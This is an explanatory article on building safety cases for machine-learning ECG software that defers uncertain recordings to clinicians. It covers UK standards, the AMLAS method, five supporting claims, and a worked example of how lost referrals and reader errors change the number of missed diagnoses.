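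It ranks the ways to reduce risk. A safer design comes first, then protective measures in the device, and finally information for users, such as a warning. Improving the model's accuracy on noisy ECGs would count as safer design, and software that withholds its answer would count as a protective measure. A label advising clinicians to use their judgment is information for users.

The maker must also check whether a protective measure creates new hazards. A deferred ECG may go unread, so the risk file needs a separate entry for that hazard.

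England has a further standard for health software, DCB0129. It requires the maker to keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case report, which must be approved by a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with suitable training. A companion standard, DCB0160, gives similar duties to the hospital or other organisation that installs the software. This division suits deferral because the maker controls the uncertainty limit, while the hospital decides who reads the referred ECGs and how soon. Neither standard specifies how to test a machine-learning model.

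### Building the argument with AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method University of York researchers published in 2021, fills some of that gap. It divides the work into six stages, each producing evidence and a written argument connecting that evidence to a claim. Developers who find a problem at one stage return to an earlier one.

Developers start with the system around the model, identifying what could harm a patient and deciding what the model must achieve to prevent it. They then turn this into testable requirements, for instance that the model misses no more than 2% of AF among the ECGs it does not defer, on every supported recorder and up to a stated noise level.

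Data for the next stage should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For a deferral system, a complete dataset has to include ECGs that clinicians refused to read, as in the Kingston study. During model learning, the team justifies its choice of network and uncertainty method and sets the limit. Verification then keeps that limit fixed and uses data the development team has not seen.

In the last stage of AMLAS, deployment, developers test the model inside the real system and monitor whether the assumptions behind the earlier stages still hold. For example, if the safety case assumes one type of recorder, the software should check which recorder each ECG came from. AMLAS focuses on the machine-learning component, so it can support a claim that the model defers the right ECGs, but a hospital needs a wider safety case to show that someone reads them.

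### Five claims for a deferral system

The main claim of such a safety case could be that the service misses less disease with the software than without it, at a workload staff can sustain. That claim depends on five narrower ones.

To support the claim that the model detects unsuitable inputs, the safety case should include the share of those inputs that the model catches at the threshold the product will use. An AUC cannot replace this figure. Noise, unseen diseases and new recorders each need their own test.

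A safety case for deferral has to show that the model is accurate enough on the ECGs it answers. The test should enroll consecutive patients, include poor-quality recordings, and report the miss rate among answered ECGs with its confidence interval. If a model misses 16 of 800 answered ECGs with disease, the observed miss rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1% to 3.2%. If 5% of patients have the disease, finding 800 such ECGs takes about 16,000 answered recordings, plus those the model defers.

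The safety case must show that referred ECGs reach a reader in time. The time limit depends on the disease, since a suspected heart attack must be read within minutes while AF can usually wait for days. An ECG that arrives after the limit should count as lost. The Philips recall showed that a service can lose events for two years without noticing, so the safety case needs ongoing counts and regular test recordings.

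Researchers should test whether readers decide well after a deferral, using the staff who will do the work and the message that the software will display, because in the study of 259 clinicians a deferral was followed by more undertreatment. In the usability study for Viz HCM, 15 of 16 participants acknowledged the software's flag, but one failure in 16 is compatible with a true failure rate of anything from 0.2% to 30%. For some conditions, rereading the trace does not help. Clinicians cannot reliably recognise a low ejection fraction on an ECG, so a deferral by software like Anumana's would have to lead to an echocardiogram.

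The workload from deferral is manageable. A hospital should estimate it for its busiest days as well as on average, and should count healthy patients, who will usually make up most of the referrals.

A maker has to support all five claims with evidence gathered at the same uncertainty limit. It cannot, for example, combine accuracy measured at 60% coverage with workload measured at 90%.

### Missed disease in 1,000 ECGs

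An invented example shows how the claims combine. Take 1,000 ECGs from patients with a disease, of which the model alone would miss 60. With deferral, it answers 800 and misses 2% of them, while readers miss 5% of the 200 it refers. The total is 16 + 10 = 26. If a tenth of the referrals are lost, 20 patients have no reader, readers miss 9 of the other 180, and the total rises to 45. In general, the number missed is

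$$M = 1000\,\big[(1-d)\,a + d\,\big(\ell + (1-\ell)\,r\big)\big]$$

where $d$ is the share referred, $a$ the miss rate among answered ECGs, $\ell$ the share of referrals lost and $r$ the readers' miss rate. The table changes these assumptions.

| Situation | Missed |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 60 |
| Deferral as planned | 26 |
| Readers miss 10% | 36 |
| Model misses 4% of answered ECGs | 42 |
| A tenth of referrals lost | 45 |
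| Score no better than chance | 58 |
| Score no better than chance, a tenth of referrals lost | 77 |

The most important assumption is that the uncertainty score flags the ECGs the model would miss. The total is 26 misses only if the 200 referred ECGs include 44 of the 60 that the model would have missed. If the score selected ECGs at random, the model would still miss 6% of the 800 it answers, and deferral would prevent only two misses. Losing a tenth of the referrals would then make the system worse than the model alone.

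Finding 44 of the 60 misses is optimistic. On ECGs from a familiar source, the deep ensemble that Barandas and colleagues tested caught 57% of its errors by withholding 21% of its answers. At that rate, the score would find 34 of the 60 misses, and the total would be 36. If a disease were absent from the training data, the model would miss it on every ECG it answered. If the model withheld 63% of its answers on those ECGs, as that ensemble did for heart attacks, the total would be about 400.

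The model answers four times as many ECGs as it refers to readers, so a rise of one percentage point in the miss rate among answered ECGs adds eight missed cases, while the same rise in the readers' miss rate adds two. Errors among answered ECGs are also the hardest to notice in use, because nobody looks at those traces again.

A one-point change in the readers' miss rate has a smaller effect, but readers' miss rates vary far more. The model would have missed 44 of the 200 referred ECGs, or 22%, so deferral helps only if lost referrals and reading errors together cause fewer misses than that. The cardiologists in the Swiss reading study missed 28% of AF. With readers like them, the total would be 72 misses, even if every referral arrived.

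Deferral also takes up readers' time. If 5% of patients have the disease, the 1,000 ECGs come from a total of 20,000. Referring 20% of that total gives readers 4,000 ECGs, and deferral as planned prevents 34 misses, or about one for every 118 ECGs read. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the disease and on what else the readers would be doing.

### When the human is named as the safeguard

Critics of human oversight object that naming a clinician as the safeguard can hide a weak model. Such a model might answer only 100 of the 1,000 ECGs, missing two, and refer the other 900 to readers, who miss 5%, or 45. The total of 47 is lower than the 60 missed by the stronger model on its own. But readers would miss only 50 if they read all 1,000 ECGs at the same miss rate, so the software contributes almost nothing. If a tenth of the referrals are lost, the total rises to about 133.

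Product labels can have a similar effect. Anumana's software "should be applied jointly with clinician judgment", and the output of Apple's app is for "informational use only". These statements are reasonable because neither product can replace a full assessment, but they do not show that a clinician has the time, skill or information to correct an error. A maker could also use them to excuse low accuracy that nobody would accept from the software alone.

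Deferral can still be useful despite this objection. In the planned version of the example, the model and readers together miss 26 cases, fewer than either would alone, and requiring a model that works without help would give up that benefit. But the objection does mean that a total for the combined system is not enough. A safety case should also report how the model performs when it has to interpret every ECG and how the readers perform without it, using the same patients. If the combined result is close to that of the readers alone, the model adds little beyond passing ECGs to them.
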